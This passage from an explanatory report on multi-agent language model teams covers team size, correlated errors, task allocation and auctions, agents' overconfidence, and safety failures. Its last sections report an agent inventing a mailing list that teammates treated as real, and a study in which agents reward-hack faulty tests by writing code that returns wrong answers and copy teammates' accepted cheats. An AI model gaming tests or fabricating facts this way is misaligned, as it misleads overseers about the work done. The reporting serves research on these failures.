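Many teams discuss a single question instead of dividing a job. Their members often have no tools, so they are copies of a model in conversation rather than full agents. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, tested groups of one to eight. The members took turns for three rounds, and each one's input included everything the group had written so far. The first member then gave the group's answer.

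The number of tokens the model has to process in this arrangement grows roughly with the square of the group's size. Suppose every contribution has the same length. A group of n makes 3n contributions, and before each one the model has to process all the earlier ones, for a total of 3n(3n − 1)/2. A group of four processes 66 contributions, and a group of eight processes 276, about four times as many.

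Groups of small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, did worse with every member added. With models of 70 and 72 billion parameters, accuracy often rose and then fell, which Li and colleagues call an inverted U. They say this happens whenever a model is "sufficiently driven", meaning that at least two group sizes match or beat a single member. This definition excludes cases in which groups didn't help, so part of the pattern follows from the definition.

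Li and colleagues tested whether accuracy fell only because the conversations got longer by padding them all to the same length with neutral filler. Accuracy still followed an inverted U as agents were added. On abstract algebra, Qwen2.5-72B scored 60.8% with two agents, 72.6% with four and 64.7% with eight. This rules out length alone as the cause of the drop, but the content of the conversations could still be responsible. A teammate's wrong argument is harder to ignore than filler because it is about the question and may look convincing.

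The decline is less certain. Li and colleagues used 17 questions per subject and ran each test three times, so these scores correspond to 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51. Groups of four and eight differ by four answers. A second system, in which members debated instead of speaking in a fixed order, produced a larger drop with Llama-3.1-70B, from 75% with five members to 50% with six. But its accuracy on philosophy fell steadily from two members to eight, without rising first.

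The groups had a different difficulty with long problems. On questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, they did far worse than a single copy of the model that reasoned step by step. Li and colleagues attribute this to how the group splits up the reasoning. Each member continues an argument others began, and nobody is responsible for making it consistent or correcting errors that build up.

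### How many independent answers does a team produce?

If all members of a team make the same mistake, consulting more of them doesn't help. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) measure how much variety each extra member adds. The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, a French engineer who found that people pulled a rope less hard in a group than alone.

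Bertalanič and Fortuna use a formula from survey statistics to convert a team of N members into an equivalent number of independent ones:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the members' answers. If they answer independently, ρ is 0 and N_eff equals N. If they always agree, ρ is 1 and N_eff is 1, whatever the size of the team. To describe how the correlation changes with team size, they use two parameters:

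ρ = cN^(−β)

The parameter c sets the strength of the correlation, and β determines how quickly it falls as the team grows. If β is zero, the correlation stays the same and N_eff cannot exceed 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, N_eff keeps growing, but eventually much more slowly than the team.

With β at zero, this is the same formula as Amdahl's law, with c in place of contention. The curves have the same shape, but in Amdahl's law members have to wait, whereas here they all work at once and produce much the same answer.

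Bertalanič and Fortuna tested teams of up to 30. Each member answered a question alone and then revised its answer twice. In a debate, the members received all their teammates' answers before revising. In self-correction, each received only its own previous answer. The token budget grew with the team in both cases. Their fitted values for the model Qwen2.5-7B give these effective team sizes:

| Questions and method | c | β | 3 members | 10 members | 30 members |
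|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice reasoning, debate | 0.85 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Graduate-level science, debate | 0.81 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Maths word problems, debate | 0.57 | 0.014 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Maths word problems, self-correction | 0.34 | 0.252 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 5.8 |

On the maths problems, debate removed most of the variety that a large team would otherwise have had. A placebo, in which members received answers to unrelated questions, preserved about as much variety as self-correction did. The loss therefore came from what teammates wrote about the question, not from having extra text to read.

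But more variety doesn't necessarily mean more accuracy. Accuracy on the maths problems rose from about 10% for a single answer to between 26% and 28% with either debate or self-correction, and the two methods differed by less than five percentage points on all three sets of questions. Debate therefore added little, even though it used 10 to 45 times as many input tokens per effective member. A low effective team size may also be harmless if the members agree because they are right. For example, a five-member team using a stronger model, which was 87% accurate alone, had an effective team size of 1.02.

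The formula, fitted to teams of two, three and five agents, predicted the effective size of teams of up to 30 with an average error of 5.5%, so an operator can run a small trial before paying for a large team. Mixing three different models raised the ceiling on effective size for the maths problems from about 1.8 to 2.9, so even a mixed team of 30 had fewer than three members' worth of independent answers.

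### How 10,000 agents worked on one theorem

In September 2026, OpenAI released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down and produce infinite speeds. About 10,000 agents running at once found the proof in 88 hours, according to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Writing and checking a formal version in the proof-checking language Lean took another 17 hours.

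OpenAI divided the agents into groups of various sizes. Agents could message others in their group, run code and search a stored copy of the internet. Some groups received versions of the problem that required a proof, and others received versions that required a disproof. OpenAI encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, it used its programming tool Codex to collect each group's most useful ideas and included them in new instructions. OpenAI doesn't mention a shared file that all the agents had to edit.

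The agents working on the problem sent 2.7 million messages and generated about 130 billion tokens. For 10,000 agents, that averages 270 messages each, or about three an hour, with 48,000 tokens generated for every message. These averages are rough because OpenAI moved agents over from other problems during the work. A group of 10,000 has about 50 million possible pairs. If every message went to one teammate and no pair exchanged more than one message, only about one pair in 18 would have been in contact.

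Searching for a proof also has an advantage over writing a program together, because only one attempt has to succeed, and a failed one uses tokens but doesn't damage anyone else's work. If each agent independently has a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a proof, 100 agents have about a 1% chance of success, and 10,000 have about a 63% chance.

Real attempts are less independent than that, because all the agents ran on the same model and exchanged ideas. They also built on existing mathematics. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's system and a separate AI-assisted effort both relied heavily on a strategy by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

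The result shows that a team of 10,000 agents can work, but not that the team needed to be that large. OpenAI reports no attempt at the same problem with 100 or 1,000 agents. Nearly 100 agents had already solved a related problem about the Euler equations in roughly 50 hours. OpenAI then gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes and switched them to a more capable version of the model during the project. Either change may have mattered more than the number of agents.

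It also cost "millions of dollars", according to OpenAI executives cited in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents generated across all the problems they attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At that price, the share for Navier–Stokes would be $6.5 million.

Large teams can also work when each agent has its own job. In a project that cybertronai describes, one Claude Code session directed 58 workers, which reproduced 58 research papers in about 41 hours, including two overnight breaks. Cursor's browser project is a harder case because its agents shared a repository, but planners gave those agents separate tasks too.

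### What takes the place of crowding?

For agents, the nearest equivalent to a crowded floor is either a queue for a lock or a file that many agents edit. Extra members stopped helping the groups that discussed questions even though those groups had neither.

Correlated errors can explain why results level off, but not why they get worse. Under Bertalanič and Fortuna's formula, an extra member may add almost nothing, but it doesn't reduce what the others contribute. Correlated errors have no obvious counterpart in foraging robots. Two robots with the same controller still collect two different pucks, while two copies of a model that give the same wrong answer contribute only one answer. Robots that vote on the colour of a floor are a closer parallel, because they can also share an error.

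Repeated information can make a larger team worse. If every member has to process what all the others have written, the work grows with the number of pairs of members, as coherency delay does in the Universal Scalability Law. A robot that leaves a crowded area frees the space at once, but an agent's messages in a shared conversation stay in its teammates' context windows after it has stopped. Removing agents during a job may therefore help less than restarting with a smaller team.

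When context is divided among agents, no agent has all the information the job requires. Robots also see only part of their surroundings, but a foraging robot can deliver a puck without knowing what its teammates have seen. An agent proving a theorem or changing a program often can't do its part correctly without knowing about the other parts. Adding agents divides the information further, and sending all of it to every agent means they all have to process the same information.

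These causes need different remedies. Giving agents separate files reduces crowding but may leave each agent knowing less about the others' work. Mixing models makes errors less correlated but doesn't reduce how much each agent has to read.

### Do some teams work while others of the same size collapse?

Kuckling and colleagues found that some robot teams worked well while others of the same size jammed. Among experiments with language models, *Flag Game* (Pavlova and Tanaka, 2026) comes close to testing for the same pattern. Each team member receives a small part of a hidden flag and tries to identify the country. In the version that varied team size, all members used GPT-4o and exchanged messages in pairs. Each extra member added information as well as tokens, as an extra robot adds another camera.

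According to Shaw's summary for NTT Research, *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, the teams had between 4 and 128 members. The average share of members that named the right country was highest in teams of 16. Pavlova and Tanaka also classified how each run ended. They counted it as a consensus, right or wrong, if at least 85% of members gave the same answer. They counted the team as polarised if no answer reached 85% but at least two reached 25%.

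Larger teams agreed on the wrong country less often, but they split more often between the right country and a plausible alternative. In one example, the flag was France's, which has red and white vertical bands like Peru's. A team of 4 had too little evidence to decide, a team of 16 agreed on France, and a team of 64 split between France and Peru. In the team of 64, more members had seen parts of the flag that fit either country, so both answers gained support.

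This only partly resembles the robot result, where the split was between runs. In the flag experiment, the members of a single team split into two camps. Counting how each run ended can still reveal either kind of split, which an average would hide.

The other experiments in this section mostly report averages, and some have few runs. Yadav and colleagues ran each main condition five times. Teams of 20 GPT-5-mini agents completed 121 tasks on average, with a margin of error of 51. Such a wide margin could reflect ordinary variation between runs, or a mixture of teams that worked well and teams that hardly worked.

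Five runs can easily miss a collapse. If a tenth of teams of a certain size jam, there is a 59% chance that none of the five will. A 95% chance of seeing at least one jam requires 29 runs. That is affordable for short games, but Carlini's compiler project cost just under $20,000, so running it 29 times would cost more than half a million dollars for a single team size.

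## Should language model agents be assigned tasks, bid for them, or choose for themselves?

After an operator chooses a team's size, the team still needs a way to divide the work. Central planning and auctions both depend on roughly accurate estimates of utility, but these estimates are much less likely to be accurate for language model agents than for robots.

### Five ways to organise the same work

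Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, three agents each attempt the whole job, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator directs three agents for up to five rounds and checks their work.
- In a decentralised team, three agents debate for three rounds and try to agree.
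- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but its workers can also message each other.

In the latest version of the study, nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic worked on six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Anthropic withdrew one of the models before the researchers ran two of the benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark. These are the average success rates:

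| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% (centralised) | 55% (independent) |
| Web research | 32% | 35% (decentralised) | 21% (independent) |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 63% | 66% (decentralised) | 56% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% (independent) | 28% (centralised) |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | 51% (hybrid) | 44% (independent) |
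| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 57% | 35% (hybrid) | 17% (independent) |

The results range from a relative gain of 80.8% on financial analysis to a relative loss of 70.0% on crafting, largely because of how the tasks depend on each other. In the financial work, one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third assessed a firm's operations, whereas the crafting steps had to be done in order. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall in three turns. In a centralised team, only one of the three agents did necessary work, because the other two were assigned to research the recipe and check the inventory, although the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.

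None of the teams held an auction or kept a list of tasks for members to claim. The independent agents all did the same task, so their poor results don't show that agents work badly when they choose separate tasks.

Kim and colleagues report matching budgets at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial. A centralised team took 27.7 turns on average and a single agent 7.2, so the team had about 170 tokens per turn and the single agent about 670. Some of the loss on crafting may therefore come from splitting a fixed budget across more turns. The matching also looks incomplete, because the settings they list allow a single agent 10 steps but a team of three agents 45 (three steps per agent in each of five rounds).

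### How firm is the 45% threshold?

Kim and colleagues also report that teams stop helping once a single agent scores above about 45% on a job. The figure comes from a regression, a formula that predicts success rates from 19 factors, including the model's general ability and the number of tools. In simplified form, the part that concerns team size is:

effect of more agents = 0.040 − 0.236 P

Here P is a single agent's score on the same job, measured in standard deviations above the average. The effect turns negative when P exceeds 0.17, or a score of about 45%. The exact threshold is uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155.

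The 260 results come from only six benchmarks, so they are not independent. When the researchers allowed for this, only two of the effects they rechecked remained statistically significant: a single agent's score, and the interaction between that score and a measure of error amplification. When they separately corrected for testing 19 effects at once, the significant effects were a single agent's score, the number of tools, and a penalty for inefficient teams on jobs with many tools. Only the single agent's score remained significant under both corrections.

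Kim and colleagues take this as confirmation of the threshold, but the effect that passed is a different, positive one, meaning that success rates are higher on jobs where a single agent does well. The threshold depends on the −0.236 term in the formula, which failed both tests, with p-values of 0.105 and 0.084 against the usual limit of 0.05. The rule did fit 94% of 16 further comparisons on the bug-fixing and command-line tasks. But those scores rest on 20 tasks each, and a single agent that scores high partly by luck will tend to look better than the team. Falling returns are plausible, since a strong agent leaves less room for improvement, but the 45% threshold is a rough guide at best.

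The full formula explains about 37% of the variation in results held back for testing (R² = 0.373). A version with only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%, so the measures of coordination add almost nothing. The full formula correctly predicted the best structure for 87% of held-back configurations. For each of three newer models doing web research, though, it predicted that the hybrid structure would be best, but a centralised or decentralised team did better.

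The study's figures for error amplification are 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones, with a single agent at 1. Kim and colleagues estimated them from the tokens in the agents' logs, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause. Failure rates differ much less. Single agents fail 53% of the time, centralised teams 54% and independent teams 63%, so the figures don't mean that an independent team fails 17 times as often as a single agent. It still makes sense that centralised teams have a lower figure than independent ones, since an orchestrator can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer.

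### Should a planner dictate every action?

An orchestrator can control its workers closely or leave most decisions to them. *Self-Resource Allocation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares three levels of control in a simulated kitchen, where agents fetch ingredients, cook dishes and deliver them before the orders expire. In the first version, a strong model chose every agent's actions. In the second, the strong model wrote a plan and revised it only when an order arrived, finished or expired, and cheaper worker models chose their own actions. In the third, the workers had no plan.

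These are the results with Claude 3.7 as the strong model and Llama 70B as the workers:

| Method | Orders completed by 3 agents | Cost | Orders completed by 6 agents | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workers decide alone | 22 | $12.00 | 40 | $26.00 |
| Claude plans, workers act | 57 | $9.40 | 77 | $15.90 |
| Claude dictates every action | 66 | $22.70 | 98 | $27.10 |

With a plan, the same six workers completed almost twice as many orders for about 40% less money. Dictating every action produced the most orders, but planning produced more orders per dollar, with 4.8 against 3.6 for six agents and 6.1 against 2.9 for three.

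The comparison changes both the method and the model choosing the actions, because Claude chose them in one version and a cheaper model chose them in the other. Amayuelas and colleagues did not test Claude planning for Claude workers. When GPT-4o was the strong model, the two methods completed nearly the same number of orders over all six team sizes, 212 with dictated actions and 219 with a plan and Llama workers. Dictating actions therefore has no clear advantage in itself. Cursor also separates planning from execution, with planners that create tasks and workers that write the code.

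The quality of the plan matters too. Six Llama workers completed 77 orders with Claude's plans but 42 with GPT-4o's. Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models from the same company in centralised teams, and found some evidence that the workers' strength matters more than the orchestrator's. Strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one in all three cases, for example 42% against 37% with Claude models. The differences were two to five percentage points on 100 tasks, so they may be due to chance.

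A planner also needs information about what its workers can do. In the kitchen, Claude had trouble inferring this from their behaviour. When Amayuelas and colleagues gave Claude each worker model's measured success rate, the agents completed more orders per dollar, especially when some workers were weak.

They also gave language models small assignment problems in which every cost was known. Larger models found the best assignment more often, but they were expensive and still made mistakes. The Hungarian method solves such problems exactly, in a fraction of a second, and an orchestrator can call it as a tool. A language model is more useful for estimating the costs, which the Hungarian method can't do.

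### Choosing without negotiating

Agents can also choose their own tasks if they have a way to settle clashes. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Goal Assignment for Path Planning using Large Language Models*, Ismayilov, Wen and colleagues (2025) used language models to choose goals for two to six simulated robots on a grid with obstacles. Each robot had its own copy of the model, which ranked the goals without consulting the others. The copies then exchanged rankings, and if two chose the same goal, the lower-numbered robot got it. Ordinary software worked out the routes.

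The aim was for the last robot to arrive as early as possible. With the best assignment, it arrived after an average of 13.9 steps. GPT-4.1 needed 15.5 steps if it ranked the goals once and 15.1 if it ranked them again at every step, while a greedy rule that sent each robot to the nearest free goal needed 17.9. But GPT-4.1 had a table of the distance from every robot to every goal, and without it needed 17.7 steps, hardly better than the greedy rule. Another model, LLaVA, kept changing its choices and needed 28.0 steps, more than the 20.5 for a random assignment. Robot soccer designers had to guard against the same constant switching.

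A fixed ranking doesn't account for how much farther a robot must travel if it gives way. Suppose robot 1 is 3 steps from goal G and 5 from goal H, while robot 2 is 4 steps from G and 8 from H. Both prefer G. If robot 1 takes G because its lower number gives it priority, robot 2 needs 8 steps to reach H. If robot 2 takes G instead, both robots reach their goals within 5 steps.

Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?*, kept the exchange of rankings but let the models settle clashes themselves. Whenever robots clashed, each one's copy of the model named the robot that should have the goal, without contacting the others. If they all named the same robot, that settled the matter. If not, the robots waited a step and the models tried once more, after which the system chose at random. The researchers ran 500 trials with each of seven small models:

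| Model | Clashes settled at the first attempt | Average steps with the fixed ranking | Average steps when the models decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 99.0% | 14.1 | 13.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 96.6% | 14.4 | 13.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 95.9% | 18.1 | 15.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 90.9% | 16.2 | 14.8 |
| Phi-4 14B | 90.2% | 15.3 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 70.7% | 18.2 | 17.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.6% | 18.3 | 17.4 |

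The best possible average was 13.2 steps. Most clashes involved two robots, so two models naming a robot at random would have agreed about half the time. Agreement isn't enough, though. Qwen settled almost all its clashes but caused more than twice as many as the Gemma models, because its initial rankings were worse.

Identical models tend to choose the same task, as when all of Carlini's agents worked on the same bug. In this experiment, their similarity also helped them resolve the resulting clashes. But the conditions were very favourable, because every copy had the same complete information, including the cost of each option, and a prompt explaining that its teammates were identical models. Robots each running a short program could have picked the lowest-cost option from the same figures and agreed every time, much as soccer robots do when they all run the same assignment algorithm. Agents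 that share a code repository rarely have such figures. The self-organised programming teams that Mieczkowski and colleagues tested chose tasks without them, and were typically slower than a single agent.

### What one overstated bid can do

When nobody has a table of true costs, a team may have to ask its members for estimates. In the earlier example with two robots, A had utilities of 10 for task 1 and 9 for task 2, and B had 9 and 0. The best assignment, with A on task 2 and B on task 1, was worth 18. Now let A and B be language model agents, and suppose B claims a utility of 10 for task 2:

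| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A, reported and true | 10 | 9 |
| B, reported | 9 | 10 |
| B, true | 9 | 0 |

Based on the reported figures, the best assignment is A on task 1 and B on task 2, for a total of 20. The actual total is 10, because B achieves nothing on task 2.

An auction with prices makes this mistake after two bids. A bids for task 1, B bids for task 2, and neither has a reason to switch. A central planner makes the same mistake if it runs the Hungarian method on the same reports. Central allocation protects a team from false estimates only if the planner gets its estimates from a source other than these reports, such as a record of past results.

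This can happen even when B is honest, because B may be wrong about its own ability. Robot designers could ignore strategic bidding because they had programmed the robots to bid honestly, but honesty doesn't correct a mistaken estimate. Auctions that reward truthful bids, such as the Vickrey auction, don't help either, because B is already reporting what it estimates.

Overconfidence does less damage in this example if it applies equally to both tasks. If B added 10 to both of its true utilities, it would report 19 and 10. The correct assignment would then appear to be worth 28 and the other 20, so the team would still choose correctly. When every member must take exactly one task, adding a constant to all of one member's reports changes every possible total by the same amount. Software agents often aren't limited to one task each. If one model can take any number of tasks, and each task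 goes to the highest bidder, a model that overstates its utility for every task may win them all.

Discounting all of B's reports by the same percentage doesn't fix the mistake. If the planner halves them to 4.5 and 5, the wrong assignment still scores higher, 15 to 13.5. No positive multiplier works, because B's report for task 2 stays higher than its report for task 1. The planner has to know that B is unreliable on tasks like task 2 in particular.

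### Do agents know when they will succeed?

An agent's estimates of its chance of success may be too high on average, or they may fail to separate the tasks it can do from those it can't. Researchers often measure this separation with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

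Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested three models on 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent, built on the same model as the one doing the work, estimated the chance of success. Before the work began, it could read the code but not run it, roughly like an agent making a bid. Afterwards, it could also examine the proposed solution.

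| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Gemini's estimates of success before the work averaged 99%, so they were almost no help in identifying difficult tasks. Asking more bidders might not have exposed the problem, because all three models made the same prediction beforehand on 87% of the tasks, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

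Rescaling the estimates can correct their average. It reduced the typical gap between GPT's stated confidence after the work and its actual success from 42 percentage points to 1. But rescaling doesn't change the order of the estimates, so it can't help an agent tell its successes from its failures. When Kaddour and colleagues told the reviewing agent to look for bugs, Claude and Gemini distinguished the two better, although the improvement was not statistically significant.

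In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025), models were offered nine contracts in a row, each for a small programming task, and decided whether to accept each one. Succeeding at an accepted task earned $1 and failing cost $1. Each model could solve about half the tasks, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while a model that correctly predicted which tasks it could solve would average about 50 cents per contract offered.

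All the models were overconfident. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many contracts even after repeated failures. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 came to earn more, mainly by accepting fewer contracts. Their ability to tell good contracts from bad ones improved only slightly. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates. Better reasoning about whether to bid would therefore have helped little without better estimates.

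If all the bidders are copies of one model, their bids may contain no useful information. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports on small Qwen models that attempted simulated household tasks several times each. Their confidence before the first step hardly predicted which attempts at a given task would succeed, with AUROC scores of 0.53 and 0.40. When the smaller model always generated its most likely text, it stated 50% confidence on each of 64 tasks. Identical robots usually bid differently because they are in different places, but fresh copies of a model have no such difference, so an auction between them is close to choosing at random. Copies that have already read different files may be an exception.

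### An auction that corrects the bids

In Agora, the auction system by Zhou and colleagues, a planner splits a question into at most four steps and merges steps that depend closely on each other. Each language model then outputs a confidence score, from 0 to 1, that it can do a given step, and Agora adjusts this score using the model's past results on similar questions. The adjustment differs between types of question, so it can correct an error like B's, which a single discount can't.

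The model with the highest score wins the step:

score = p^γ − βC

Here p is the adjusted confidence and C is a combined measure of price and speed, scaled from 0 to 1. The parameter γ, which is at most 1, reduces the importance of small differences between high confidences, and β sets how much C matters. Suppose γ is 1 and β is 0.1. An expensive model with an adjusted confidence of 0.80 and a C of 1 scores 0.70. A cheaper model with an adjusted confidence of 0.75 and a C of 0.2 scores 0.73 and wins.

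No money changes hands, so the models have no financial reason to lie. But picking the highest bid favours whichever model overestimates itself most, an effect that economists call the winner's curse. Zhou and colleagues measured the damage by running the auction with and without the adjustment. On each benchmark, two models competed for the work:

| Benchmark | Stronger model alone | Auction with raw confidence | Auction with adjusted confidence |
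|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 89.5% | 90.0% | 93.3% |
| General knowledge and reasoning | 68.1% | 67.5% | 71.9% |
| Scientific programming | 44.2% | 42.3% | 44.4% |
| Questions about scientific papers | 48.2% | 46.9% | 56.9% |
| Mathematics with images | 53.3% | 49.3% | 55.3% |

The auction did worse than a single model on four of the five benchmarks when it used raw confidence, but better on all five when it used adjusted confidence. The largest gain came on questions about scientific papers, where the two models had different strengths. Grok was better at finding the relevant material and won 81% of those steps, while Qwen was better at strict reasoning and won about a third of the reasoning steps, mostly harder ones. The gain on scientific programming was negligible, and Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because they had built the adjustment from competitive programming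 problems.

The table overstates what the auction alone contributes. On general knowledge, splitting questions into steps raised the score from 68.1% to 70.0% before any bidding. The final 71.9% also relied on feedback about which answers were correct, which a team wouldn't normally have. Without that feedback, the score was 70.7%, so the auction added only 0.7 percentage points.

Bidding also takes more computation for agents than for robots. A robot can calculate a distance with almost no computation, but Agora needs a separate query for every model and step, or 12 queries for three models and four steps. These queries are short because the models only have to output a number. Agents that first read through a repository, as Kaddour and colleagues' did, use far more tokens, and every losing bidder's reading is wasted unless it helps with a later task.

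### Which robot results survive?

Dependence between tasks matters for agents as it did for robots. Gerkey and Matarić limited their analysis to independent tasks because linked tasks make utilities unreliable. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, teams gained most on separable work and lost most on sequential work. Zhou and colleagues also recommend merging closely linked steps and giving them to one model. The evidence from agent teams is still fairly thin, because the contrast between separable and sequential work comes mainly from two benchmarks, one on financial analysis and one on crafting.

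The auction guarantees still hold mathematically, but only for the reported utilities. If every report is within δ of the true utility and an optimal method assigns n tasks, the reported total of any assignment is within nδ of its true total. The chosen assignment has the highest reported total, so its true total is at most 2nδ below the best possible. This loss is trivial for robots whose distance estimates are accurate to within a few centimetres. But for ten tasks worth up to 1 point each, with estimates off by as much as 0.4, the loss could be as much as 8 points out of 10, which makes the guarantee nearly worthless.

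The guarantee that sequential auctions keep total travel within twice the shortest possible is even harder to transfer. It requires a given trip to be equally long for every robot and in both directions. Writing code has no obvious equivalent to such a trip, because the effort of moving from one file to another depends on what the agent has already read.

For most agent teams today, a planner should probably assign tasks using measured success rates and leave the details to the workers. Agents can choose for themselves when there are many separate tasks and a lock prevents two agents from claiming the same one. Bidding is worth the overhead mainly when the models have different strengths and the team has records of how each model has done on similar tasks.

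Such records miss any improvement in a model that never wins a task. *COALESCE* (Bhatt, Del Rosario and colleagues, 2025) tested a system in which agents could pass tasks to cheaper outside agents. The system cut costs by 20.3% when it sometimes chose at random, which gave neglected agents a chance, but by only 1.9% when it always made the choice that looked best.

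## Does robot research predict safety failures when agents share permissions?

The robots in Goldberg and Matarić's pen could waste time or drop a puck, but they couldn't leak a customer's records or make a payment. Language model agents can do both, and some of the resulting failures involve more than one agent. Four kinds appear in tests and incidents from 2025 and 2026:

- An agent makes something up, and its teammates treat it as fact.
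- An agent copies a teammate's misconduct.
- A group settles on an outcome that its members would not choose alone.
- An agent uses authority that nobody meant to give it.

Robot research anticipates false information well and group effects in part. It offers little warning of copied misconduct or misused authority.

### A mailing list that never existed

In mid-2025, four agents in the AI Village, a public experiment, were organising an event in San Francisco. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a 93-person mailing list and told a teammate, Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts, although several people told them the list had never existed. Claude Opus tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and produced a list of the agents and the help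 desk.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, report that the mistake took up more than eight hours of each agent's time. In their account, the empty file made a false statement look supported by evidence, because every agent that came across it took it as proof that the list was real. This happened even though the team included models from different companies. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

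Roboticists have studied false information for decades, and their work helps explain this case. In Parker's truck example, robot B took over the unloading because no boxes arrived, regardless of what robot A reported. The agents here could similarly have treated the list as missing until someone produced a name from it. A vote like the one Pacheco and colleagues used to resist Byzantine robots would not have helped, because all four agents acted as if the list existed and all their evidence came from o3.

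When agents do have separate sources, some can detect a liar. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using only reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped enough to expose the lies, but nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable. When the scout lied more often, Mythos 5 still chose the right route about 85% of the time, while Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Newer models generally did better, so this failure may become less common as models improve.

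### Copying a teammate's cheat

Misconduct can spread even when every agent has the correct facts and knows the rules. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for every round it worked, and registered each design and its predictions in advance.

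Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test, so correct code always failed. Agents were instructed not to tailor their code to particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An honest agent could submit code that failed or report the faulty test. A cheating agent typically wrote code that returned the wrong answer needed to pass the test. In the team versions, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code. Software usually labelled each entry "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't.

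Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, 94% cheated once the record contained an accepted cheat, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. These figures are for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model behind about 80% of the agents in the study. Another experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
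| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Luna's cheating rate was 44% with no cheats to copy, far above the 7% for agents working alone. The likely reason is a sentence in the team instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to single agents, 30 of 68 cheated. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they had an empty record and weren't given the sentence.

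Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

### Why rejecting the cheat didn't stop it

Vaid considers two explanations for the copying, and the evidence supports both. Agents may treat the "accepted" label as permission, or they may copy the cheat because it shows them how to pass an otherwise impossible test. Adding a line that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, so the label matters, but most agents still copied the cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Rejected cheats were marked as forbidden, but agents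 could still see how they worked. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats would stop the spread.

Warnings from an honest teammate worked best before the system had accepted the cheat. After the same warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled, compared with 82% when it was labelled "accepted". A second warning reduced cheating further. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

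The effect carried over to new work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though the record was now empty, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so starting a new session removed most of the effect.

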